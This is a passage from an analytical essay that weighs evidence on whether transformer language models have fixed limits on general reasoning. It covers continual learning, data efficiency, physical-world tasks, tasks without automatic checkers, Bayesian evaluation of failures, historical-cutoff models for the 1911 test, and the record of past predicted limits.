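The autumn's mathematical results refute the claim that these systems can answer only questions much like those whose answers are in their training data. The results are strong evidence of general reasoning, in eggsyntax's sense, within mathematics. If the unreleased model that Alpöge used differs from the standard transformer in some important way, its results are evidence about that newer design, but the October release and the spanning-tree algorithm came from another company's models.

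LeCun's argument that errors accumulate also fails for systems that can check their work. If each line of a proof had a one-in-a-million chance of an irreparable mistake, a proof of 17.4 million lines would be correct about three times in a hundred million. Alpöge's proof is that long and is correct, because Lean catches mistakes and the model can repair them. The result doesn't establish how reliable a network is without a checker, so Marcus's claim about reliability still stands for networks working alone. Nor does the result affect LeCun's argument about the physical world or Chollet's demand for efficient learning.

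Byrnes's argument is the hardest to judge, because nobody yet knows whether the Riemann proof contains a long series of new concepts or only a very long arrangement of existing ideas. Alpöge takes the proof's difficulty as a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, which slightly favours Byrnes. If readers of the shortened version find that Claude introduced a series of new definitions that build on one another, and Anthropic didn't retrain the model during the six weeks of work, then Byrnes's prediction that a model with fixed weights can't do this will have failed.

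## Where doubt remains: learning after training, the physical world and tasks without a checker

The mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 had exact written statements, and a program could check most of the answers. Ordinary work is often different. A new employee spends months learning things nobody wrote down, a plumber works with his hands, and no program can check whether a business plan is good. People who still doubt that current systems are general reasoners now rely mostly on examples like these.

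### Learning after training

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it. Anything the model learns afterwards has to stay in its context window, the text it can take in at once, or in notes that the harness stores and later puts back into the prompt. The network doesn't change, so it has to process the lesson again on every use. Updating the weights would change how the network handles all its input without taking up room in the context. But updates are expensive, and one that helps with some tasks can make the model worse at others.

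A model's context can hold a lot, and keeping its earlier reasoning there brought GPT-6 Astra close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. But each of those games is short compared with a job.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much leading models benefit from experience over a longer series of tasks. In one of its six domains, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for some other goods. The model can make up to 15 trial queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so knowing the layout helps. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables, so some of what the model has learned becomes false.

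Each system was tested both with its past experience and with a fresh start on every question. The gain from experience is the difference between the two scores, divided by the difference between the fresh-start score and a perfect one. A system that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The highest gain, 25.4%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record in its context. When the same model kept its own notes, the gain was 18.2%. A more elaborate note-keeping method, ACE, had a gain of only 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost more than any other system. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback.

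These results support the doubters, but 25.4% is less bad than it sounds because it is measured against a perfect score rather than human performance. In a task about monitoring radio channels, for example, full marks require reporting channels that don't appear until later scans, which nobody could do at the start. Asawa and colleagues also didn't test any system that updates its weights, so they couldn't establish that frozen weights were the problem.

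Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues at Apple (2026) compared the two ways of learning directly in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four environments, including bugs in one software project and measurements in a simulated laboratory. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. The table gives the best result for each approach.

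| What the model could change | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights only | 37.0% |
| Context only | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Here the model learned better from a record of past attempts than from weight updates, and combining the two was only slightly better than using the record alone. But the record also made the model careless, and in the database tasks it increasingly submitted answers without running a single query. Updating the weights by reinforcement learning restored much of this checking without making the model look up information it already had.

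Prompts and notes did worse in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which trained another small model on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions and keeps its weights fixed, raised the financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Only one of the eight methods finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels, and it updates the weights while keeping the model close to its previous behaviour.

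The two studies don't really conflict. Apple's tasks came from the same few environments, so old attempts remained useful. GEPA had only one set of instructions to rewrite for subjects as different as finance and biology. A harness could keep separate notes for each subject, but then it would have to find the right notes for each task.

That gets harder as notes accumulate. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, warns that searches of a growing store return more and more outdated or poor entries. Summarising the store to save space also loses information. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites a measurement by Zahn and Chana in which this kind of compression lost 60% of the facts. Most of these experiments cover only tens of tasks, so they may well overestimate how useful notes would be after a year in a job.

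Weight updates have similar problems. *Cortex* (2026) describes a method for moving information from context into weights. It found that freezing the parameters changed by earlier updates didn't protect what the model had learned, because later updates still affected the computation around those parameters. Rehearsing old questions helped considerably. The paper also suggests that some experience can't be conveyed in text and may have to be learned another way. Learning to play the violin is probably an example.

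Some of the forgetting may come from the transformer itself. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) proves that linear attention, a simplified form that blends its inputs more evenly, causes interference between successive tasks in the context, even when the model's weights don't change. Standard attention can give irrelevant text almost no weight, so the interference could be much smaller in practice. Training can prepare a model to learn from its context. In *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026), a network first learns how to classify things from labelled examples in its context. It can then learn new categories from examples added to its memory, with no further training.

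Most of this shortfall is therefore in memory, although failing to drop a belief that feedback has contradicted is a failure of reasoning. Developers freeze a model's weights because nobody has a method of updating them that stays reliable over a long period, not because the transformer requires it. These experiments don't test Byrnes's stronger claim, because none requires a model to learn a long series of concepts that build on one another.

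### How much data people and models need

People are often said to learn from far less data than models do, but that depends on what counts as data. LeCun compared the two again in a November 2026 interview, described in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). He estimated that a typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens and that nearly all the public text on the internet comes to about 100 terabytes. He now put what a child sees at about 2 megabytes a second, a tenth of his earlier figure. By the age of four, that also adds up to roughly 100 terabytes. Since the child and the model receive about the same number of bytes, the comparison no longer suggests that models lack data, only that their data is of a different kind.

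If we count words, people learn far more efficiently than the model. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for twenty years takes in about 220 million words, while the model trained on 20 trillion tokens, roughly 90,000 times as many. The model also learns dozens of languages and professions from its text, so the comparison exaggerates how much it needs for any one skill, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

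The gap mostly disappears if we count only practice at the new skill. In *Reason to Play* (2026), people solved 76% of the levels in a set of games, typically after about 73 steps. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 87% in a similar number of steps. Networks that learned the games from scratch by reinforcement learning usually needed 10 to 100 times as many, so pretraining seems to give a model much of what people bring to a new game from past experience.

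People still seem to recover from setbacks better than agents do. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared college students with agents, including one built on Claude Opus 5, over repeated attempts at unfamiliar games. After a worse attempt, people set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, and agents did so 22% of the time. The best people did better when a game required new strategies, perhaps because they explored more widely. Agents did better at long sequences of actions and exact calculation. They also led in one game about inferring hidden rules, but patience may explain part of that lead, because some people eventually stopped running tests.

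The much larger gap in total data comes at least partly from the training method, since developers have had plenty of text and little reason to use less of it. Researchers don't know whether a transformer could learn as much from 220 million words as a person does.

### The physical world

LeCun repeated his criticism of language models at the RAISE summit in July 2026, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers them a dead end. He argues that systems trained on discrete symbols fail when data are continuous and noisy, as they are in driving and housework. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but only after vastly more practice than any human learner gets, so driving is better evidence that machines learn inefficiently than that they can't do the task.

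In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that language models often make mistakes when people ask them about a map or a physical scene. The article also describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model gave sensible routes between two points but did badly when it had to make a detour, whereas someone with a mental map of the city would find another street.

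The experiment is good evidence that a network can predict directions well without learning an accurate map. It doesn't show that transformers can't learn an accurate map, because other training data, such as journeys full of detours, might have forced the network to learn one. Mitchell also has doubts about the proposed alternative. She complains that "world model" has come to mean whatever current systems lack, and that nobody knows exactly what such a model should represent.

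LeCun's newest evidence comes from *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026), which tested whether text models and image models rate the same scenes as similar. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, they found the ten most similar pictures according to an image model and the ten most similar captions according to a text model, then counted how many of the ten matched. Chance would produce about 0.1 matches. Qwen2.5-72B, with 72 billion weights, averaged 1.5, while their own text model averaged 1.8 with only 109 million weights.

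The difference lies in the training. A language model learns to predict how a text continues, and the start and end of a text share an author's wording as well as a subject. Balestriero and LeCun instead trained their model to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same scene. "A dog runs on the beach" and "a puppy plays by the sea" share hardly any words, so the model has to represent the scene and ignore the phrasing. The same network, trained on the same texts to predict the next token, averaged only 1.1 matches.

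That last comparison is the most useful because only the training objective differs. Both versions are transformers, so the study supports LeCun's criticism of next-token prediction but is not evidence against the architecture. The comparison with Qwen is less fair because an image captioner wrote most of the small model's training texts, which gave the model indirect information from pictures. In one run without those captions, the average fell from 1.1 matches to 0.6. The large language models in the comparison also date from 2024.

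Balestriero and LeCun did not test reasoning, driving or robots, and their theory doesn't cover systems that predict the results of actions, which LeCun says a planner needs. Some readers still drew much broader conclusions from the result. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, quotes an influencer's verdict that LeCun had been right.

A robot controller called JEPA Dots does predict the outcomes of its actions. Its prediction of what will happen if the arm picks up the red cup should be the same whether the instruction was to fetch the red cup or the blue one, so its designers use the instruction only to choose actions, not to predict outcomes. According to 智东西's *智澄AI联合清华、斯坦福发布世界模型，参数仅3910万* (2026), JEPA Dots succeeded 84.9% of the time on LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks, with only 39 million weights. Two small vision-language-action models, which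 turn camera images and instructions into movements, had scored 78.7% and 82.8%.

This is a modest lead over small models. A much larger transformer, OpenVLA-OFT, had reached 97.1% on LIBERO in 2025, so transformers can evidently control a robot arm well in simulation. JEPA Dots also uses attention, and it had trained on all 40 tasks in its test. None of these scores measures how well a robot would cope in a kitchen it had never seen, and testing LeCun's argument would require comparing robots with young children in that kind of setting.

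Current systems fall short in the physical world mainly in perception and motor skill, though predicting what will happen to a falling glass also takes simple causal reasoning. The evidence points to the training objective and the data as the causes of this shortfall. A person with little dexterity can still reason well, so a robot's clumsiness would count against general reasoning only if it came from bad predictions or plans.

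### Tasks without an automatic checker

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, which a program can provide for mathematics and software. For a question such as whether a reply is helpful, developers usually train a second model on people's preferences to do the scoring, according to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026). A checking program takes almost no compute, gives the same answer the same score every time and is harder to exploit than a trained model. The guide therefore recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked by a program.

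Even a program can give the wrong score. In the last database task that Mirtaheri and colleagues describe, the model had to count loans in two categories. The task didn't specify an order for the results, but the grader accepted only one. None of the 64 attempts passed, though those shown in the paper had the right counts in a different order. A model trained on many such scores would learn to meet the grader's unstated requirements as well as to do the task.

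The effect of lacking a checker is easiest to see in writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) says that models trained without a checker tend to produce fluent but poor text, and tries to fix this by training a reward to recognise expert writing. Tao's mixed verdict on AI's mathematical explanations fits this pattern, since the systems have improved at proofs but evidently haven't become equally good at explaining mathematics.

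Some carry-over is possible with better rewards. One method is to score an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether an essay addresses the main objection. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study that combined rubrics for open questions with automatic checks for closed ones and got better results than with either alone. The two kinds of training seem to help each other. But a model usually applies the rubric, so part of any improvement may come from learning to write answers which that model gives high scores.

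*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) avoids graders by turning a task such as summarising into a game. The software secretly makes one player a spy. The players do the task, then examine the results and vote on who the spy is. Because the software assigned the spy role, it can score the votes exactly. Players also get a higher reward for their own work if it attracts little suspicion. The game provides a checkable reward when the quality of the work can't be checked directly, but a summary can avoid suspicion without being good.

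Eggsyntax's experiments with invented scientific domains come closer to open-ended research. A model had to choose its own experiments and interpret the results, while the experimenter, who had made up the rules, could tell whether it was right. Models could characterise the domains only up to some level of complexity, and not reliably, so they had some ability to investigate without a checker, but less than a scientist would need. Newer models may do better. Real research also requires choosing a worthwhile question, which these experiments didn't test.

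Thore Graepel, one of the main creators of the Go program AlphaGo, thinks the missing ability needs a different architecture. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) summarises his argument, which starts from a famous move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The network that predicted human play gave the move about a 1 in 10,000 chance. AlphaGo chose it because a separate search through thousands of continuations found that it led to a better position. Graepel argues that a language model's chain of thought only prolongs the intuitive step, like that network's prediction. He says the model keeps no explicit record of its hypotheses and its confidence in each, and often makes up its explanations afterwards. He wants a system with such a record and an independent judge that allows a belief to change only when the evidence supports it.

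David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, objected that all this is true of people too. Graepel replied that people reason poorly on their own but much better with pen and paper and the scientific method. Duvenaud then suggested that a language model with similar tools would meet Graepel's standard. That seems right, so the disagreement is partly about harnesses. Astra's notes on unfamiliar games already included explicit plans and programs that compared its predictions with what happened.

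Another critic dismissed the discussion as pointless, so Graepel asked him whether language models are reliable where nobody can verify the answer, whether they have produced powerful new scientific theories, and whether he would let one decide his medical treatment. The critic conceded "not yet" but blamed current reinforcement learning rather than the architecture. The evidence favors his explanation, because similar networks do very well in fields with reliable rewards and poorly in some without them.

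Graepel could answer that in those fields the checker is the independent judge he says the network lacks. That is true of a proof that a model repairs each time Lean rejects it, but less convincing for the spanning-tree algorithm, whose acceptance didn't depend on a formal checker. In fields such as medicine or business strategy, models fall short in reasoning itself, because they have to judge arguments that no program can score. A model can train on the outcomes of decisions in these fields, but the outcomes may take years to arrive, and a good decision can still turn out badly.

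## What evidence could establish a fixed limit

Current systems still do badly at learning on the job, at physical tasks and at work that a program cannot check. A fixed limit would apply to every model of the same basic design, so one success by any such model would show that the weakness is not a fixed limit. A failure shows only that the model tested cannot do the task when used in that way.

### How much one failure should count

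Suppose an undecided observer gives a 50% chance that some limit is fixed and a 50% chance that it is contingent. A new model then attempts the task. If the limit is fixed, the model will almost certainly fail, say with a probability of 0.95. (The remaining 0.05 allows for a leaked answer or a scoring mistake.) If the limit is contingent, the model may well fail anyway, because nobody has yet found the right training or prompt. Let that probability be 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the limit is fixed after one failure is

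(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.475 / 0.775 ≈ 61%.

A success would lower it from 50% to 11%, and to zero if the researchers could rule out leaks and scoring mistakes.

Five independent failures would raise the figure to 91%. But five models trained with much the same text and methods will tend to fail for the same reason, so the later failures add much less evidence than the first.

Better testing helps more than repetition. The probability of failure under a fixed limit is already 0.95, so a failure can become much stronger evidence only if it is less likely under a contingent limit. If researchers tried so many prompts, training methods and tools that a contingent limit would survive them only 10% of the time, one failure would raise the observer's confidence in a fixed limit from 50% to about 90%.

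Faulty tests have the opposite effect, making models look less capable than they are. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 model answers that had been marked wrong on six physics tests and found that only 12 were real physics errors by the model, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). Some leading models had scored as low as 30%, and scores rose to as much as 94% after the physicists fixed the questions. A model would fail the faulty questions whether or not it had a fixed limit, so those failures are not evidence of one.

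### A theorem about the whole system

The best-known theorems about transformers concern a single forward pass, so they don't apply to a model that writes out its steps or runs code. Given unlimited memory, such a system can run any program. A theorem about what the system could compute could therefore rule out general reasoning only if no computer could reason generally.

A theorem that established a fixed limit would have to name a class of tasks and prove that no practical amount of training produces a system that solves them, even when the training includes human text and reinforcement learning and the system has notes and tools. Such a theorem is hard even to state, because nobody has a mathematical description of human text. Abbe and colleagues' result about training from random weights has roughly the right form, but real reasoning models don't start from random weights when they learn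 to reason.

The theorem would also have to cover problems of a realistic size, since a failure that begins at a trillion tokens would never matter in practice. And it must not apply equally to people. A proof that no finite learner can master every possible rule, for example, would not be enough, because the human brain is also a finite learner.

### A flat curve

An experiment could show that performance on a task doesn't improve as developers use more computation. Prompting can miss an ability, as it did with GPT-3 on WiC, so each model tested would need fine-tuning on the task, with as many examples as it can benefit from. It doesn't matter here if fine-tuning teaches the models something new. If they still fail, poor elicitation is no longer a likely explanation.

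The scoring should also give partial credit, because all-or-nothing scoring can hide steady progress. The test has to be large, too. On a two-choice test with 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a score near 50% by about 1.6 points in either direction. If performance rose by one point for every tenfold increase in computation, researchers using that test could easily miss the three-point gain over a thousandfold range, but they would see it clearly with 20,000 questions.

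Even a perfectly flat curve covers only the range tested, and on some artificial tasks a transformer makes no progress below a certain threshold. Flat curves over several orders of magnitude would still be good evidence that scale alone won't remove a limit. To show that a fixed limit is probable, researchers would need similar curves for quite different training methods, and producing them would be expensive.

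### A mechanism that predicts new failures

An explanation of why models fail can predict failures on problems that no experiment has tested. For example, the one-column carrying rule in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B can be used to predict which sums they will probably get wrong. But other transformers learned to carry properly, so the rule doesn't follow from the transformer design. To establish a fixed limit, researchers would have to show that the mechanism follows from the design itself and that the predicted failures occur in models with very different training.

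Byrnes's argument comes closest to establishing a fixed limit, because he uses a model's fixed number of layers and frozen weights to predict that it can't learn linear algebra from textbooks alone.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) names a mechanism he thinks language models lack, but he doesn't derive its absence from the network itself. Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases and their results, and abduction produces a new hypothesis to explain an observation. He argues that Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by induction, and that deduction can't supply axioms because it starts from them. He concludes that Einstein made an abductive "jump", which he considers language models "structurally incapable" of making.

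Ruling out induction and deduction is a reasonable argument about Einstein, but it doesn't establish that a language model can't make the same jump. A model can write down new hypotheses, so the question is whether it can find good ones when data are scarce. Zahavy thinks it would need a physically consistent model of the world, built from images and other sensory data as well as text. His claim can at least be tested, because it implies that a language model without such a world model would fail to find general relativity if it hadn't read about it.

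### Predictions made in advance

Sceptics and enthusiasts can both avoid refutation. The writer Ian Leslie complains in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI* (2026) that sceptics changed what they meant by reasoning once AI solved hard mathematical problems, while enthusiasts answer every gap in AI's abilities with "Not yet."

A model's failure is better evidence of a fixed limit if a sceptic predicted it before the model appeared. The prediction should name the task, the systems it covers, the tools and computation they may use, the passing score, the deadline and a probability. The two sides must also give clearly different probabilities. If the sceptic gives a 95% chance of failure and an opponent gives 20%, a failure should move an undecided observer from 50% to 83% confidence in the sceptic's view. If they give 95% and 90%, it should barely move the observer. Developers might train on the task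 once they hear of it, so the sceptic should keep the questions secret and leave them with someone both sides trust.

A fixed limit would hold at any date, so failure to succeed by a predicted date isn't enough to establish one. Failure by 2030 would refute a prediction of success by then, but it wouldn't by itself refute a prediction of success in 2040.

### The 1911 test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed training a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *DeepMind CEO* (2026), a newspaper report, states that he added that a system that succeeded would be AGI. The test is attractive because the theory was unknown in 1911 but within reach, since a person found it four years later.

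Asking an existing model to ignore everything after 1911 would be much cheaper, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when its connection to the question is indirect. Disguising the physics doesn't work either. In an experiment described in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model with 20 billion weights had to pick which of two rival explanations, such as relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, reinterpreted the known facts. It chose correctly 87% of the time when it saw the real names. When the researchers replaced every name, it scored 48% or 53%, depending on whether they included statistics on how well each explanation fitted, compared with 50% for guessing. But it was still right about relativity every time, because the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) identifies the theory.

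That leaves training a model from scratch on old text, which several groups have done. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such model, TypewriterLM, and compares it with others. The table gives each model's score on easy multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing gets about 25%. It also gives the share of historical events before each model's cutoff that the model's best version could describe and date correctly.

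| Model | Text up to | Weights | School science | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 34.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | not tested |
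| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | not tested |

There are others. Ranke-4B comes in versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and *GPT-1905* stops just before special relativity.

The independent researcher Michael Hla has made the most direct attempt at the test in his project Machina Mirabilis. He trained a model on text from before 1900, then prompted it with observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and with Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), reports that the model mostly failed, and usually imitated the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related.

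This failure is almost no evidence for or against a fixed limit. Models of this kind get most easy school science questions wrong, so everyone should have expected them to miss general relativity, whatever they think about larger models. In terms of the calculation above, the probability of failure is close to 1 under both views.

A much stronger model would need much more text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A typical large model today trains on about 20 trillion tokens. Scanning errors also waste some of the old text. With the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to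 about 70%. Unless developers find ways to train equally capable models on much less text, the 1911 test may be impossible to run on a model as capable as the ones people are arguing about.

Later knowledge also gets into the training data. Talkie had learned about Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to journals that libraries had catalogued under the year of their first issue, so later volumes passed the filter. They found few such leaks, but one stray physics textbook could be enough to produce a false success. A success refutes a claimed limit only if leaked text can't explain it.

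The years just before the cutoff pose the opposite problem, because people write up events for decades afterwards and the model's training text excludes those later accounts. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose knowledge fades from around 1820, because the court chronicles of the following reign were compiled only in 1856. A model trained on text up to 1911 may likewise be weak on the physics of 1905 to 1911, which included special relativity and Einstein's first work on gravity. If that text is only in English, it will also lack most of the original papers.

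Levine and colleagues built a useful control for talkie, a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of training computation, but trained on text from the web. If the twin can't follow a derivation of general relativity even after reading modern physics, it's unsurprising that the old model can't invent the theory. The test would become informative once the twin could do advanced physics and the old model still couldn't discover the theory.

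Even then, a failure would be evidence that the system can't make Zahavy's jump, not that it lacks the general reasoning people have. Nearly all the physicists who had the same journals as Einstein also failed the 1911 test.

### Easier tests with old text and invented laws

Levine and colleagues also gave old-text models a less demanding task. They put a few short Python programs in the prompt and asked the models, which had never read about a digital computer, to write new ones. The models did far worse than their modern counterparts, and every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is a modest achievement, but it suggests that the model understood the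 idea of an inverse. The share of problems that the models solved at least once in 100 attempts was low, but it was rising slowly with training computation.

Researchers can also keep the answer out of the training data by inventing it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes artificial worlds with hidden laws, in which a system has to find a simple theory. Leading models can take such a test without modification, people can take it too, and researchers can repeat it with new laws as often as they like. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) goes further and scores four stages of scientific discovery separately. One stage is checking a theory for a wrong step or an unexplained mechanism. Separate scores could show whether models fail only at Zahavy's jump or at the ordinary work around it.

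An experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues shows what an informative failure might look like. They trained a model on orbits from many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something useful, but when they examined what it had learned, they found a different wrong law for each solar system. This is more informative than a low score because it shows what went wrong. But the model was specialised, and a reasoning model that can write and test equations might do better.

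An invented law is probably easier to find than a real one, because somebody has already thought of it, so finding invented laws would not guarantee discoveries in real physics. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* points out that if systems found the laws of invented worlds but produced no new theory of the real one, the reason might be that physics has no simple, testable revolutionary theories left to find.

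### What would establish generality

No single success, not even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, can establish that a system is a general reasoner, because the claim covers a huge range of tasks. The evidence has to come from a broad sample of them. People with no connection to the developer should choose the kinds of task after training has ended, include some that have no automatic checker, and test humans on the same tasks.

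The number of kinds of task tested limits what anyone can conclude. If a system failed at 5% of all kinds of task, it would have about a 5% chance of passing 60 kinds chosen at random (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Passing all 60 would be fairly strong evidence that it fails at fewer than 5% of kinds. To show with the same confidence that it fails at fewer than 1%, it would have to pass about 300. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, but they are all small puzzles on a grid, so for this purpose they are closer to one kind of task than to 135.

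Each kind of evidence for a fixed limit has a counterpart that would count against one. Someone could prove that a training method produces the exact rule for a wide class of problems. Performance could keep rising on tasks that nobody had trained the models for. Interpretability researchers could find a general procedure inside a network and correctly predict that it would work on inputs far outside the training range. Optimists could register the tasks on which they expect success and a date after which they would concede. The most striking evidence of the five would be a model making a discovery after training only on text from before the discovery, with no leaks.

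### The record of predicted limits

Some predictions of limits failed almost immediately. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports that people in the field were still arguing in 2020 that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3 came out that year and added two-digit numbers perfectly when given solved examples.

The prompts that Marcus and Davis used against GPT-3 are harder to judge. In *My Bet* (2022), Scott Alexander tried six of the prompts they had published as failures on a newer version of GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of 6. He had similar results with nine earlier prompts that GPT-2 had failed. He concluded that when Marcus says a model can't do something, a bigger model usually can within a year or two. He also bet a reader called Vitor that image generators would stop making comparable mistakes within three years.

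Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied by running nearly their whole set again.

| Result | 2020 (157 tests) | 2022 (80 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 71 (45%) | 40 (50%) |
| Failures | 70 (45%) | 32 (40%) |
| Flawed answers | 16 (10%) | 8 (10%) |

With so few tests, a rise from 45% to 50% could easily be luck. Some answers had also got worse. In one prompt, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly said seven in 2020 but said five in 2022. Davis and Marcus found the new version less bizarre and less likely to wander off the subject, but they graded strictly and gave little credit for that. For example, they failed a sensible answer about eating soup without a spoon because it also suggested asking for a fork.

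They rightly objected that Alexander's method of retesting only past failures can reveal improvement but never decline. GPT-3's answers are also partly random, which makes the problem worse. A model with an even chance of passing each prompt would, without improving, pass about three of any six prompts it had failed before, and it would pass four or more about a third of the time. GPT-3 wasn't that random, but Alexander's six prompts were still weak evidence of progress. The weakness Marcus and Davis had described largely persisted over those two years.

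Eggsyntax's forecasts of June 2024 have the advantage of being probabilities. Four of them can be compared with what happened, at least roughly.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving on Blocksworld and ARC as they scale | 75% | They did, though much of the gain came from training on reasoning |
| Models on their own reach 85% on ARC before hybrids with tools do | 10% | o3 got 87.5% in December 2024, but outside the official spending limit |
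| The next generation reaches 85% with Python and repeated calls | 60% | Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 85% by late 2025 |
| The generation after that does so | 75% | Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 |

The outcomes don't exactly match the wording of the predictions, but the predictions were clearly too low. Eggsyntax was unsure about the models and still underestimated them, most of all when they worked without tools. Chollet and Knoop had expected language models to stall far below 85%.

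It is hard to find a test that someone clearly predicted language models would never pass and that a leading model has since failed under good conditions. Marcus expected in 2024 that automatic verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far it has, but he was predicting uneven progress rather than a fixed limit. LeCun's prediction about the physical world and Byrnes's about long series of new concepts have not been refuted, mainly because nobody has run the decisive test. Optimists have been wrong too. In 2023 many people expected harnesses such as AutoGPT to turn language models into effective agents, but a year later the results were still disappointing.

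### Why failed predictions are weak evidence about the next one

Past failed predictions are weak evidence that the next predicted limit will also be overcome, because they weren't a random sample. Critics usually pick tasks that the newest model only just fails at, since those make the most surprising examples, and developers then work on the best-known ones. Many of the predictions also came from a few people with similar arguments, so ten failed predictions don't amount to ten independent tests.

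A fixed limit would probably become apparent only after all the contingent limits had been overcome. Until then, the record of progress would look much the same whether or not a fixed limit existed. Suppose the chance of a record like the present one is 0.9 if there is no fixed limit and 0.7 if there is one that systems have not yet reached. An observer who initially put the probability of a fixed limit at 50% should then lower it only to 44%.

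Alexander acknowledged that his results didn't prove Marcus wrong. He gave the example of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which responds with a greeting and starts over if someone says hello an hour into a conversation. A programmer could easily fix that, and then fix the next flaw a critic pointed out, but the critic would still be right that ELIZA had no real intelligence.

The record is evidence against treating something the newest model can't do as proof that an essential ability is missing. But Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra comes from a theory of how information moves through the network, not from a failure of that kind, so the frog and cranberry juice examples give little reason to expect it to be wrong.
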